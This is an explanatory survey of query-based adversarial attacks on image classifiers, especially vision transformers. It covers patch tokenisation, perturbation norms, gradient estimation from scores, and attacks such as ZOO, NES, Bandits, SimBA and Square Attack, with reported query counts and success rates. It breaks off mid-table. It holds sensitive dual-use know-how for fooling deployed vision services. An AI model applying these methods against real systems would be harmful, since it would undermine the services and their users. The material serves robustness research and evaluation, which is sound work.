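# Query attacks on vision transformers: finding small adversarial perturbations from scores or labels

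## Background: vision transformers, adversarial examples and what a query reveals

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat", often with a probability for every label it knows. A change too small for a person to notice can make most neural-network classifiers return the wrong label. In a query attack, an attacker looks for such a change without seeing inside the classifier, by sending it pictures and using each answer to choose the next one. Researchers first developed these attacks against convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the picture. Vision transformers (ViTs), which came later, start by cutting the picture into square patches, and some newer attacks also organise their search by patches.

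### How a vision transformer classifies an image

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the ViT by changing the transformer, a network design for text, as little as they could. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, and its central operation, attention, compares every vector with every other. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so giving each pixel its own vector would require about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. The ViT shortens the sequence by giving each patch of pixels one vector instead.

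A picture of height $H$ and width $W$ with $C$ colour channels splits into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$, each with $P^2C$ values. The standard input is a 224 × 224 colour picture, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels form a 14 × 14 grid, which makes 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The patches cover the whole picture without overlapping, so together they hold all 196 × 768 = 150,528 values. With 32 × 32 patches, the same picture gives 49 patches of 3,072 values.

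The model then multiplies each flattened patch $x^i$ by a learned matrix $E$, which turns it into a vector of length $D$, the token. $D$ is 768 in ViT-Base, the same as the number of pixel values in a patch, but that is a coincidence of this size: ViT-Large uses 1,024. Because attention ignores order, the model adds a learned position vector to every token. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence:

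$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\ x^1E;\ x^2E;\ \dots;\ x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

These 197 vectors pass through twelve layers in ViT-Base. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small network that processes every token separately. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write out the attention step. Three learned matrices turn each token $z_i$ into vectors $q_i$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ (the $q$ stands for "query", an unrelated use of the word). The model compares $q_i$ with the $k_j$ of every token, rescales the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average:

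$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $q_i$. Each layer runs several such comparisons in parallel and combines their results. After the last layer, a linear step takes only the class token as input and produces one number per class. Softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

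If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the pixels of a single patch, that patch's token changes by exactly $\delta E$, and the other 196 vectors entering the first layer stay the same. Attention can then carry the change to all of them in one step. A CNN doesn't separate patches this way, because its filters cross the boundaries of any grid and a local change spreads outward from neighbour to neighbour. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, a CNN has this neighbourhood structure built into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. Whether an attacker can exploit the separation between patches depends on how unevenly the final label responds to noise in different patches, which can't be determined from the architecture alone.

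### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They used it for an image that a network had classified correctly but misclassified after a hardly perceptible change. They altered handwritten digits by changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the targeted network misclassified every altered digit. When they instead added random noise about sixteen times as strong, a person could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and an attacker has to find a good direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

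An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Either way someone has to say what counts as a small change, and the usual yardsticks are norms of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, the altered picture minus the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three common ones. Take a grey picture of four pixels with $\delta = (0.03,\ 0,\ -0.04,\ 0)$:

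- $L_0$ counts the altered pixels. Here it is 2. In a colour picture, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, here 0.04.

These norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. If every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture changes by 0.05, or about 13 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, $L_\infty$ is 0.05 but $L_2$ is 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4. Turning one black pixel white gives an $L_2$ of only 1.7 but an $L_\infty$ of 1, the largest possible. A limit on one norm therefore does little to limit another. None of the norms measures human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge.

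### What one answer reveals

How hard the search is depends on what the model returns. The kinds of access run roughly from most to least informative, with invented numbers for a picture of a cat:

| Access | What the attacker gets for one picture |
|---|---|
| Full gradients | All probabilities, and how each would respond to a tiny change in any of the 150,528 values |
| All probabilities | One number per class, 1,000 of them for ImageNet, the standard photo benchmark |
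| Top-k probabilities (k = 3) | tabby 0.62, tiger cat 0.21, lynx 0.05 |
| Top-k labels (k = 3) | tabby, tiger cat, lynx, in that order |
| One label | tabby |

Attacks that use full gradients require the model's weights and are called white-box. All others are black-box. The US standards institute NIST (2025) divides black-box attacks by feedback into score-based attacks, which use probabilities or similar scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only labels. The order in the table is strict only for a fixed k, because five ranked labels without scores can't be derived from one label with its score, or vice versa.

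All the black-box rows have counterparts in commercial services. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite a Clarifai filter for indecent pictures that returned a probability for each of its two classes, Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for a few top classes, and Google Photos, which showed labels without scores. They ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet CNN under three of these conditions, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the model returned all probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top label and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label.

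That spread is specific to one family of methods from 2018, and better algorithms can change even the order. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for top-k scores, the output that real services most often return. They adapted a strong score-based attack to the case where only the top label's score is visible. It beat the earlier method but mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label, so nobody had yet found a good way to use the extra information.

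Why labels cost so much more is easiest to see in the untargeted case. If the probability of "tabby" falls from 0.90 to 0.89, a score-based attacker knows that the last change helped. A label-only attacker sees "tabby" both times. The only question such an attack puts to the model is whether the label is still the original one, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the attacker expects a flip with probability $p$, the average information in the answer is

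$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \le 1$$

It reaches one bit only at $p = 1/2$. A query that the attacker expects to flip the label one time in a hundred yields about 0.08 bits. It pays, then, to query near the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes, because there either answer is plausible. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, built their attack on binary answers from exactly that region. (The name of the wrong label could carry more, up to about ten bits with 1,000 classes, but an attack that checks only for an error throws this away.)

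Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, turned the same counting into a theorem. They represent the attacker's strategy as a binary tree in which each fork is a query and each leaf is the perturbation rule the attacker ends up using. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, the tree has at most $2^q$ leaves. If no single rule works against more than a fraction $s$ of the classifiers that training might have produced, an attacker who must succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ needs at least $\log_2((1-\kappa)/s)$ queries. With $s$ at one in a million and $\kappa$ at 0.01, the minimum is 20 queries. The theorem covers two-class problems and an attacker who knows everything except the training data and any randomness in training. The bound can't be calculated for a ViT without an estimate of $s$.

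Counting bits suggests why structured perturbations might need fewer queries. Many $L_\infty$ attacks push every value up or down by the full limit. Specifying one such pattern for a 224 × 224 colour picture takes 150,528 bits, so a thousand yes-or-no answers, which give at most one bit each, cannot recover a particular one. A pattern with a single sign per patch and colour channel takes only 196 × 3 = 588 bits. However, an attacker needs only some pattern that works, not a particular one, and this count doesn't show that coarse patterns work.

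### Two goals under one name

Papers on query attacks pursue two different aims, and their numbers don't mix. One aim is to cause any error within a fixed perturbation size, using as few queries as possible. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, work this way. For a classifier $C$, an original picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and a sequence of queries $x_1, \dots, x_T$ whose values all stay between 0 and 1, the problem is

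$$\min\ T \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_T) \ne y,\quad \|x_T - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\quad T \le T_{\max}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size limit and $T_{\max}$ is the query budget, the most queries the attack may make on one image. For ImageNet, Krone and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 and $T_{\max}$ to 10,000, and stop at the first error they find.

The other aim turns this round: the attack has a fixed number of queries and must find the smallest perturbation it can. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, state it as

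$$\min_{x' \in S}\ \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') \ne y,\quad |S| \le T$$

where $S$ is the set of pictures sent to the model and $T$ is now the fixed budget. Attacks of this kind usually begin with a heavily distorted picture that the model already gets wrong, and spend their queries shrinking the distortion. They have an adversarial example from the start, so "did it succeed?" means nothing until someone names a size.

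The success rate supplies that size. It is the share of pictures for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both limits:

$$\text{SR}(\varepsilon, T) = \frac{\text{pictures with an error found at size} \le \varepsilon \text{ within } T \text{ queries}}{\text{pictures attacked}}$$

Evaluators normally attack only pictures that the model already classifies correctly. When Krone and colleagues ran SimBA, an older score-based attack, on a ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches, it reached a success rate of 80.4% with a median of 690 queries. That median can mislead because it covers only successful attacks and leaves out the fifth of pictures on which SimBA had still not succeeded after 10,000 queries.

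In principle the success rate connects the two aims. If a size-minimising attack reaches a median $L_2$ of 2.0 after 1,000 queries, its success rate at $\varepsilon = 2.0$ and $T = 1{,}000$ is about one half. But a method tuned for one aim tends to score poorly on the other, so a ranking of attacks under one aim is weak evidence about their ranking under the other. Suya and colleagues conclude from their survey that attacks which estimate gradients are better at shrinking a perturbation, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better at a fixed size, especially in $L_\infty$.

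### Why evaluators use query attacks

Many deployed models give users only their outputs. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) notes that some commercial models return a single label without any probability, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) makes a similar point about systems such as autonomous cars, whose internal decisions outsiders can't observe. Queries also cost money. At the prices Ilyas and colleagues quote for the Clarifai filter, $2.40 per thousand after the first 2,500, a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. The number of queries is therefore a rough measure of an attack's cost, unless the attacker builds the adversarial image on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target.

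The other reason is that query attacks need no gradients. Gradients can mislead an evaluator because some models return useless ones. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) stresses that when an attack fails on such a model, the failure shows that the attack estimated the gradient badly, and the model may be no safer. A search that uses only scores or labels avoids this problem, though it has others.

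An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, as Carlini and Wagner put it, because success proves that a small harmful change exists but failure may just reflect a poor search. Mahmood and colleagues' results show how loose this bound can be. They attacked a ViT-Base on ImageNet with full gradients and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.062. The model still classified 23.1% of the images correctly after a simple one-step attack, but 0% after a stronger multi-step attack. So when a query attack fails on an ordinary ViT at that limit, the most likely explanation is that a harmful change existed and the search ran out of queries.

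Real attackers do not necessarily use query attacks. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, among which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, with no sign of an optimised search.

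## Estimating a gradient from probability scores

An attacker who sees only class probabilities can't compute the gradient directly, but can approximate it by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *ZOO* against a large ImageNet classifier, and two 2018 attacks, NES and Bandits, needed far fewer queries. Newer attacks have mostly replaced all three, and Krone and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with searches that estimate no gradient. Gradient estimation is still relevant to label-only attacks, which *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) judges by how closely their estimates align with the true gradient.

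### Two queries give one slope

The attacker first needs a single number to push down. For untargeted attacks, ZOO uses the gap between the log-probability of the correct class $y$ and that of its closest rival:

$$f(x) = \log p_y(x) - \max_{k\ne y}\log p_k(x)$$

With "tabby" at 0.62 and "tiger cat" at 0.21, $f$ is about 1.08. It reaches zero when the two probabilities are equal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the logarithm essential because a well-trained network often assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

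Let $v$ be a direction in image space, scaled to length 1. The slope of $f$ along $v$ is $\nabla f\cdot v$, where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small step $h$ in either direction gives

$$f(x \pm hv) = f(x) \pm h\,\nabla f\cdot v + \tfrac{h^2}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv \pm O(h^3)$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the curvature term:

$$\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x-hv)}{2h} = \nabla f\cdot v + O(h^2)$$

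For example, if $f$ is 1.084 on one side of $x$ and 1.080 on the other, with $h = 0.01$, the slope is about 0.2. Comparing $f(x+hv)$ with $f(x)$ instead takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs to query $f(x)$ only once for all directions. The error from curvature then remains, and *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) bounds it by $Lh/2$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change.

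A smaller $h$ reduces these errors but magnifies any inaccuracy in the scores. If each value of $f$ is off by up to 0.0005, the two-sided slope can be off by 0.05 at $h = 0.01$ and by 5 at $h = 0.0001$, the step that ZOO uses.

### One value at a time: ZOO

Repeating this for every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries and gives the gradient at only one point. ZOO's target, a CNN called Inception-v3, takes 299 × 299 pictures, so each gradient would need 536,406 queries.

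ZOO therefore estimates the slopes of only 128 values in each round, using 256 queries, and changes only those values. It also searches over a noise image of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges before adding it to the photo, so there are 3,072 unknowns instead of 268,203. The attack caused misclassifications for 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photos within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries. The average $L_2$ size of the perturbations was 1.20, against 0.37 for an attack with full gradients.

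A small noise picture limits which perturbations the search can find. For one photo of a bagel, the 32 × 32 search found none that caused a misclassification, although it may have run out of rounds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same bagel classified as a "grand piano", enlarging the noise picture in stages to 64 × 64 and 128 × 128. This attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the stages.

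### All values at once: NES

The alternative is to change every value at random and keep whatever the score reveals about that mixture. Ilyas and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. It draws random vectors $u_i$ with independent Gaussian entries and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

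Each pair of queries measures the slope along $u_i$, and $u_i$ is then added to the total in proportion to that slope. The part of $u_i$ that lies along the gradient always contributes with the right sign, while the rest is equally likely to point either way and so tends to cancel. *AutoZOOM* (2018) made the same switch from single values to random directions.

The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed step according to the sign of $\hat g$, clips the picture to keep the perturbation within the size limit, and repeats. In the targeted test described earlier, where $f$ was the target class's probability, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, so the median of 11,550 queries corresponds to 231 steps. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, even though each estimate is poor.

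### Why dimension sets the price

How poor can be worked out exactly. Suppose the attacker measures the slopes along $n$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ that have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, in a space of $d$ dimensions. Let $g$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. The natural estimate is

$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

which is the projection of $g$ onto the directions tried. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that no other estimate from the same answers aligns better with the gradient. Its cosine with $g$ is

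$$\cos(\hat g, g) = \frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g\cdot u_i)^2}$$

If the attacker tried all $d$ directions, the squares would add up to 1. No direction is special, so each contributes $1/d$ on average, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\big] = \frac{n}{d},\qquad \cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}$$

For a standard ViT input, 100 directions (200 queries) give a cosine of about 0.026. A cosine of 0.1 takes about 1,500 directions, and 0.5 takes 37,632. Drawing the directions independently, as NES does, barely changes these numbers while $n$ is far below $d$. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) derives an error formula for this case that replaces $n/d$ with $n/(d+n-1)$.

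The NES attack on Inception-v3 used 25 mirrored pairs per step, so each estimate had a cosine of roughly 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack still worked because it takes many steps, and the components along the gradient add up while the random components mostly cancel. Even a single step can work with a rough estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) changed each image value by 0.05 in one step, with a random 20% of the signs set to match the true gradient and the rest chosen by coin flip. This caused more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures to be misclassified.

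The choice of $n$ has little effect on the total number of queries. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that, with the best step length, the guaranteed drop in $f$ is proportional to the squared cosine. Doubling $n$ doubles both the progress and the number of queries per step, so the total grows in proportion to $d$ for any $n$. Their convergence proof covers smooth convex functions. A classifier's $f$ is not convex, so the result is a guide for attacks but isn't guaranteed to hold.

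### Reusing old estimates and neighbouring pixels: Bandits

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to a least-squares estimate, which is in a precise sense the best available if the gradient could point anywhere. An attacker who wants to do better must know something about the gradient before asking. They identified two such facts:

- The gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, successive true gradients had a cosine of about 0.9.
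- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, so one number can stand for a small tile of them.

The Bandits attack keeps a guess $v$ of the gradient and carries it from one round to the next. In each round it draws a random vector $u$ and makes two queries, with the picture nudged along $v+\delta u$ and along $v-\delta u$, where $\delta$ is a small constant. It shifts $v$ towards whichever nudge gave the higher classifier loss, then moves the picture along $v$. If the pixels in each 6 × 6 tile share one value per colour channel, $v$ needs about 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 numbers on Inception-v3 instead of 268,203.

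They compared the methods in untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries. The averages cover successful attacks only:

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Average queries, $L_\infty$ | Failures, $L_\infty$ | Average queries, $L_2$ | Failures, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits, reuse only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 2,690 | 30.4% |
| Bandits, reuse and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

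Reuse doesn't lower the average in the first column because it also solved harder images, which took more queries. On the images where NES succeeded, the average query count in $L_\infty$ fell from 1,735 to 1,214 with reuse and to 703 with both reuse and tiles. But on VGG16, another CNN, the full Bandits attack failed more often than NES in $L_2$ (17.2% against 11.6%). Its settings had been tuned for Inception-v3.

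The cosine formula gives a rough upper estimate of the benefit of reuse. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that adding $n$ new directions to an old one with squared cosine $D$ gives a squared cosine of about $D + n/d$, as long as both terms are small. If the gradient turns so that its cosine with the previous one is 0.9, and turns at random relative to the error in the old estimate, then $D$ is 0.81 times the previous squared cosine. The squared cosine then settles at $(n/d)/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3 times $n/d$, so reuse would help as much as making about five times as many queries. Bandits reduced queries by a factor of only 1.4 on the images both methods solved, so either its simple update loses much of the benefit or the assumptions are too optimistic.

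### When a smaller search space pays

Tiles are one case of a general trick, which is to draw the random directions from a subspace of only $q$ dimensions. Let $s$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in that subspace. Directions inside it can only detect that share, and the symmetry argument applies again with $q$ in place of $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\big] = \frac{s\,n}{q}\quad (n\le q),\qquad \cos\approx\sqrt{\frac{s\,n}{q}}$$

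This beats $n/d$ only if

$$s > \frac{q}{d}$$

A subspace chosen at random holds a share $q/d$ of the gradient on average, so restricting the search to a subspace helps only if that subspace holds more than this share.

For square tiles of side $k$, $q/d$ is $1/k^2$. Averaging the gradient over each tile projects it onto the subspace, so the averaged gradient has a cosine of $\sqrt{s}$ with the original. Tiling helps whenever that cosine exceeds $1/k$, which is 1/6 for the Bandits tiles and 1/16 for tiles the size of a ViT's patches. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured this cosine on 5,000 images and found it fairly high even for large tiles, but they attacked only CNNs, so their result does not establish $s$ for a ViT. The same condition applies to attacks that combine patches with frequency patterns.

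Suppose that 16 × 16 tiles hold 5% of a ViT's squared gradient (an invented figure). Then $q$ is 588, and 100 directions give a cosine of 0.092 instead of 0.026. Reaching a given cosine takes about 13 times fewer directions, up to a limit of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22. The cosine stops there because 588 directions cover the whole subspace. A search of the full space would overtake it after about 7,500 directions. Cheng, Wu and Zhu also warn that a restricted search can rule out the best solution. A high $s$ makes early steps efficient but doesn't guarantee that the subspace contains a small enough adversarial perturbation.

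An attacker can avoid that risk by adding a promising direction without excluding any others. Cheng, Dong and colleagues use the gradient of another model, to which the attacker has full access, and tilt the random directions towards it. They also derive a formula for how strong the tilt should be. With 100 random directions in 150,528 dimensions, it implies that the attacker should use the other model's gradient alone once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds 0.036. The threshold is this low mostly because 100 random directions reveal little about the true gradient.

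All these formulas assume that $f$ is nearly linear over the distance probed and that the scores are exact. The first assumption is doubtful for some networks. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES performs unevenly across models, probably because some are not smooth enough for stable estimates. As for the second, small errors in the scores matter more in high dimensions. The slope along a random direction is typically $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the gradient's length, or 1/388 for a ViT input, so the attacker is comparing two almost identical scores. Rounding can hide the difference, and so can randomising the model's answers, a defence that Gu and colleagues studied on ViTs. A service that returns only a top-k list may omit the class the attacker is tracking. In the invented 5% example, the typical slope is 1/108 of the gradient's length, so a good subspace also makes the attack less sensitive to inexact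 scores.

### Learning the subspace from another model

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, tried to learn such a subspace. They begin by arguing that, near a given picture, the smallest perturbation that lifts a rival class above the correct one points along the difference between the two classes' gradients. It therefore lies in the span of all the class gradients, which has at most 1,000 dimensions on ImageNet. This argument is right to first order but doesn't help an attacker much, because the span differs from picture to picture and finding it requires gradients the attacker lacks.

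Their measurements use "rank" in another sense. They treat each colour channel as a matrix and use singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of row-times-column patterns ordered by strength. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero, for a ViT as well as two CNNs. Attacks rebuilt from the strongest 20% of patterns had a median $L_2$ size of 2.44, against 2.27 for the originals. The loss is modest, but keeping 20% isn't very restrictive. A 224 × 224 matrix made of 45 such patterns still has 18,135 free numbers out of 50,176, and each perturbation can use different patterns. Neither result establishes a small subspace that works across pictures.

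Liu and colleagues computed gradients of a CNN, DenseNet-121, on 9,000 auxiliary images and emphasised the parts that explanation methods marked as important. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on these gradients. During an attack, they draw random vectors in the compressed space, decode them into full-size noise and use this noise in place of the original attack's random directions.

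In the score-based test, they applied this to Bandits with 10,000 queries per attack and searched for the smallest perturbation size at which it succeeded. The median $L_2$ size fell from 10.55 to about 4.0 on ImageNet, and from 11.18 to about 2.7 on CUB-200, a set of bird photos. They do not specify which ImageNet network they attacked. The original Bandits may also have been a weak baseline. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, who call 4.0 a typical $L_2$ limit, reported 84.5% success on Inception-v3 with the same number of queries. That result is hard to reconcile with a median of 10.55 unless the default settings work poorly on the new networks.

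The results that Liu and colleagues identify as coming from a ViT are all for label-only attacks. The table gives median $L_2$ sizes for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, without and with the autoencoder, using one of their four explanation methods (the others give similar values):

| Label-only attack | ViT | EfficientNet (a CNN) |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.63 → 1.07 | 2.05 → 1.40 |
| Sign-Opt | 5.57 → 1.71 | 5.32 → 2.46 |
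| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10 | 2.05 → 1.32 |

Directions learned from a CNN helped against a ViT about as much as against another CNN, or somewhat more. The benefit is unlikely to come from the ViT's patches, since the autoencoder was not trained on a ViT's gradients. The choice of auxiliary images also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used 9,000 pictures from Caltech-101, a smaller collection of everyday objects, HopSkipJumpAttack reached only 1.35 on the ViT. They compared each attack with its own original version, but not with other attacks that use a second model, such as that of Cheng, Dong and colleagues. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from compression and how much from having the other model's gradients at all.

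As a control, Liu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with a linear subspace made of the 9,024 strongest components of the same gradients, and the attack did about as well as the original. That subspace has 6% of the full number of dimensions. If the break-even formula applies to this attack, the lack of any gain suggests that the subspace held only about 6% of the target's squared gradient, no more than a random subspace of that size would. Liu and colleagues attribute this to non-linear patterns in the gradients, which a linear subspace misses. For a non-linear decoder, the equivalent condition is that the squared cosine between a decoded direction and the true gradient exceeds $1/d$ on average. Anyone with full access to the target could measure this, but Liu and colleagues report only how well the attacks performed.

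## Searching with scores but without a gradient

Gradient estimators use most of their queries to estimate the gradient before they change the image. Random search skips this step. The attacker makes a random change to the image, queries the model with the result, and keeps the change if the score of the true class has fallen. Every queried image is therefore a candidate adversarial example.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, write the rule for a loss $f$, the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up. With a random direction $u_t$ and a step size $\mu$,

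$$h_t = f(x_t+\mu u_t)-f(x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}x_t+\mu u_t & \text{if } h_t<0\\ x_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker already knows $f(x_t)$ from the last accepted image, so each attempt takes one query. Only the sign of $h_t$ matters, so the steps can be much larger than those used to measure a slope. The attacks differ mainly in how they draw $u_t$.

### SimBA: perpendicular steps

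SimBA, which Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, takes its directions from a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors. It picks an unused direction $q$ and adds $\eta q$ to the image. If the probability of the correct class doesn't fall, it subtracts $\eta q$ instead, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction. An update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average.

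Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the steps simply add up. After $T$ directions,

$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2=\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t q_t\Big\|_2^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t^2\le T\eta^2,\qquad \alpha_t\in\{-\eta,0,\eta\}$$

so the $L_2$ size is at most $\eta\sqrt{T}$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the value Guo and colleagues used, 625 accepted steps reach a size of 5. Halving the step allows four times as many steps for the same size.

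Like gradient estimation, SimBA needs more queries as the dimension $d$ grows. Suppose the gradient stays constant and every direction leads to a step. After $T$ directions, the perturbation has a cosine of about $0.8\sqrt{T/d}$ with the downhill direction, where 0.8 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. At 1.5 queries per direction, this is about $0.65\sqrt{Q/d}$ after $Q$ queries, compared with $0.71\sqrt{Q/d}$ for a gradient estimate from two-query slopes. SimBA should therefore also gain from a well-chosen smaller search space.

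Guo and colleagues tried two sets of directions. In the first, each step changes one colour value of one pixel. The second uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. Adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the DCT directions but only 73% of the pixel directions. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a CNN, the DCT version averaged 1,283 queries and an $L_2$ size of 3.06, while the pixel version averaged 1,665 queries and a size of 3.98. Both succeeded on about 98% of pictures. Bandits took 5,251 queries and succeeded on 80.5%.

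In targeted attacks, searching the smaller DCT space reduced the median number of queries from 7,038 to 4,854, but the attack failed on about 2.5% of pictures even after 60,000 queries. The pixel version succeeded on every picture.

SimBA can't undo a bad step, since no later direction overlaps with it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) observed that SimBA's success rate stops rising once the perturbation reaches the size limit. Single-pixel steps are also poorly suited to an $L_\infty$ limit. With a limit of 0.05, 10,000 queries can change at most 10,000 of a picture's 150,528 values, so the $L_2$ size stays below 5, well under the 19.4 that the limit allows.

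### Square Attack: a striped start and shrinking squares

Square Attack uses the full $L_\infty$ limit, $\varepsilon$, from its first query. It divides the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ in each colour channel of each stripe. A 224 × 224 image needs 224 × 3 = 672 random signs.

The search then places a square at a random position. It draws one new sign per colour channel and sets every value inside the square to the original plus or minus $\varepsilon$. It keeps the square if the margin between the true class and its closest rival shrinks. Later squares can overwrite earlier ones, so mistakes can be undone. The $L_2$ version has to keep the total size of the perturbation fixed, so it erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed allowance in another.

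The first squares cover 5% of the picture, and the area halves at fixed points in the search. With a budget of 10,000 queries, a 224 × 224 picture and a ViT with 16-pixel patches, the schedule works out as follows:

| From about query | Side of square (pixels) | Model patches touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16–25 |
| 10 | 35 | 9–16 |
| 50 | 25 | 4–9 |
| 200 | 18 | 4–9 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1–4 |
| 8,000 | 3 | 1–4 |

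The first row follows from the patch grid. A 50-pixel side overlaps four patches, or five if it begins on the last pixel of a patch, which happens at 10 of the 175 possible starting positions. The square therefore touches 16 patches in about 89% of placements, 20 in about 11%, and 25 in about one in 300. It completely covers between four and nine patches.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares with CNNs in mind. They proved that, among shapes with a given number of pixels, a small sliding filter fits entirely inside a square in the most positions. A 3 × 3 filter has 16 positions inside a 6 × 6 square but only 10 inside a 3 × 12 strip. This argument is weaker for a ViT. The matrix $E$ is in effect a filter 16 pixels wide that moves 16 pixels at a time, so a 64 × 64 square and a 32 × 128 rectangle both fill exactly 16 patches if they line up with the grid.

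*Square Attack* gives a reason for using one sign per channel that is less tied to CNNs. If the gradient is constant over a square of side $h$, a single sign makes all $h^2$ contributions add up, while with independent signs the sum grows only like $h$. A gradient that alternates like a chessboard cancels over any square with an even side, so the search can't detect it. The paper's convergence proof covers only the version with independent signs, not the faster one used in practice.

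Tests on ResNet-50 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 separate these choices. Every version succeeded on all pictures:

| Shape of change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
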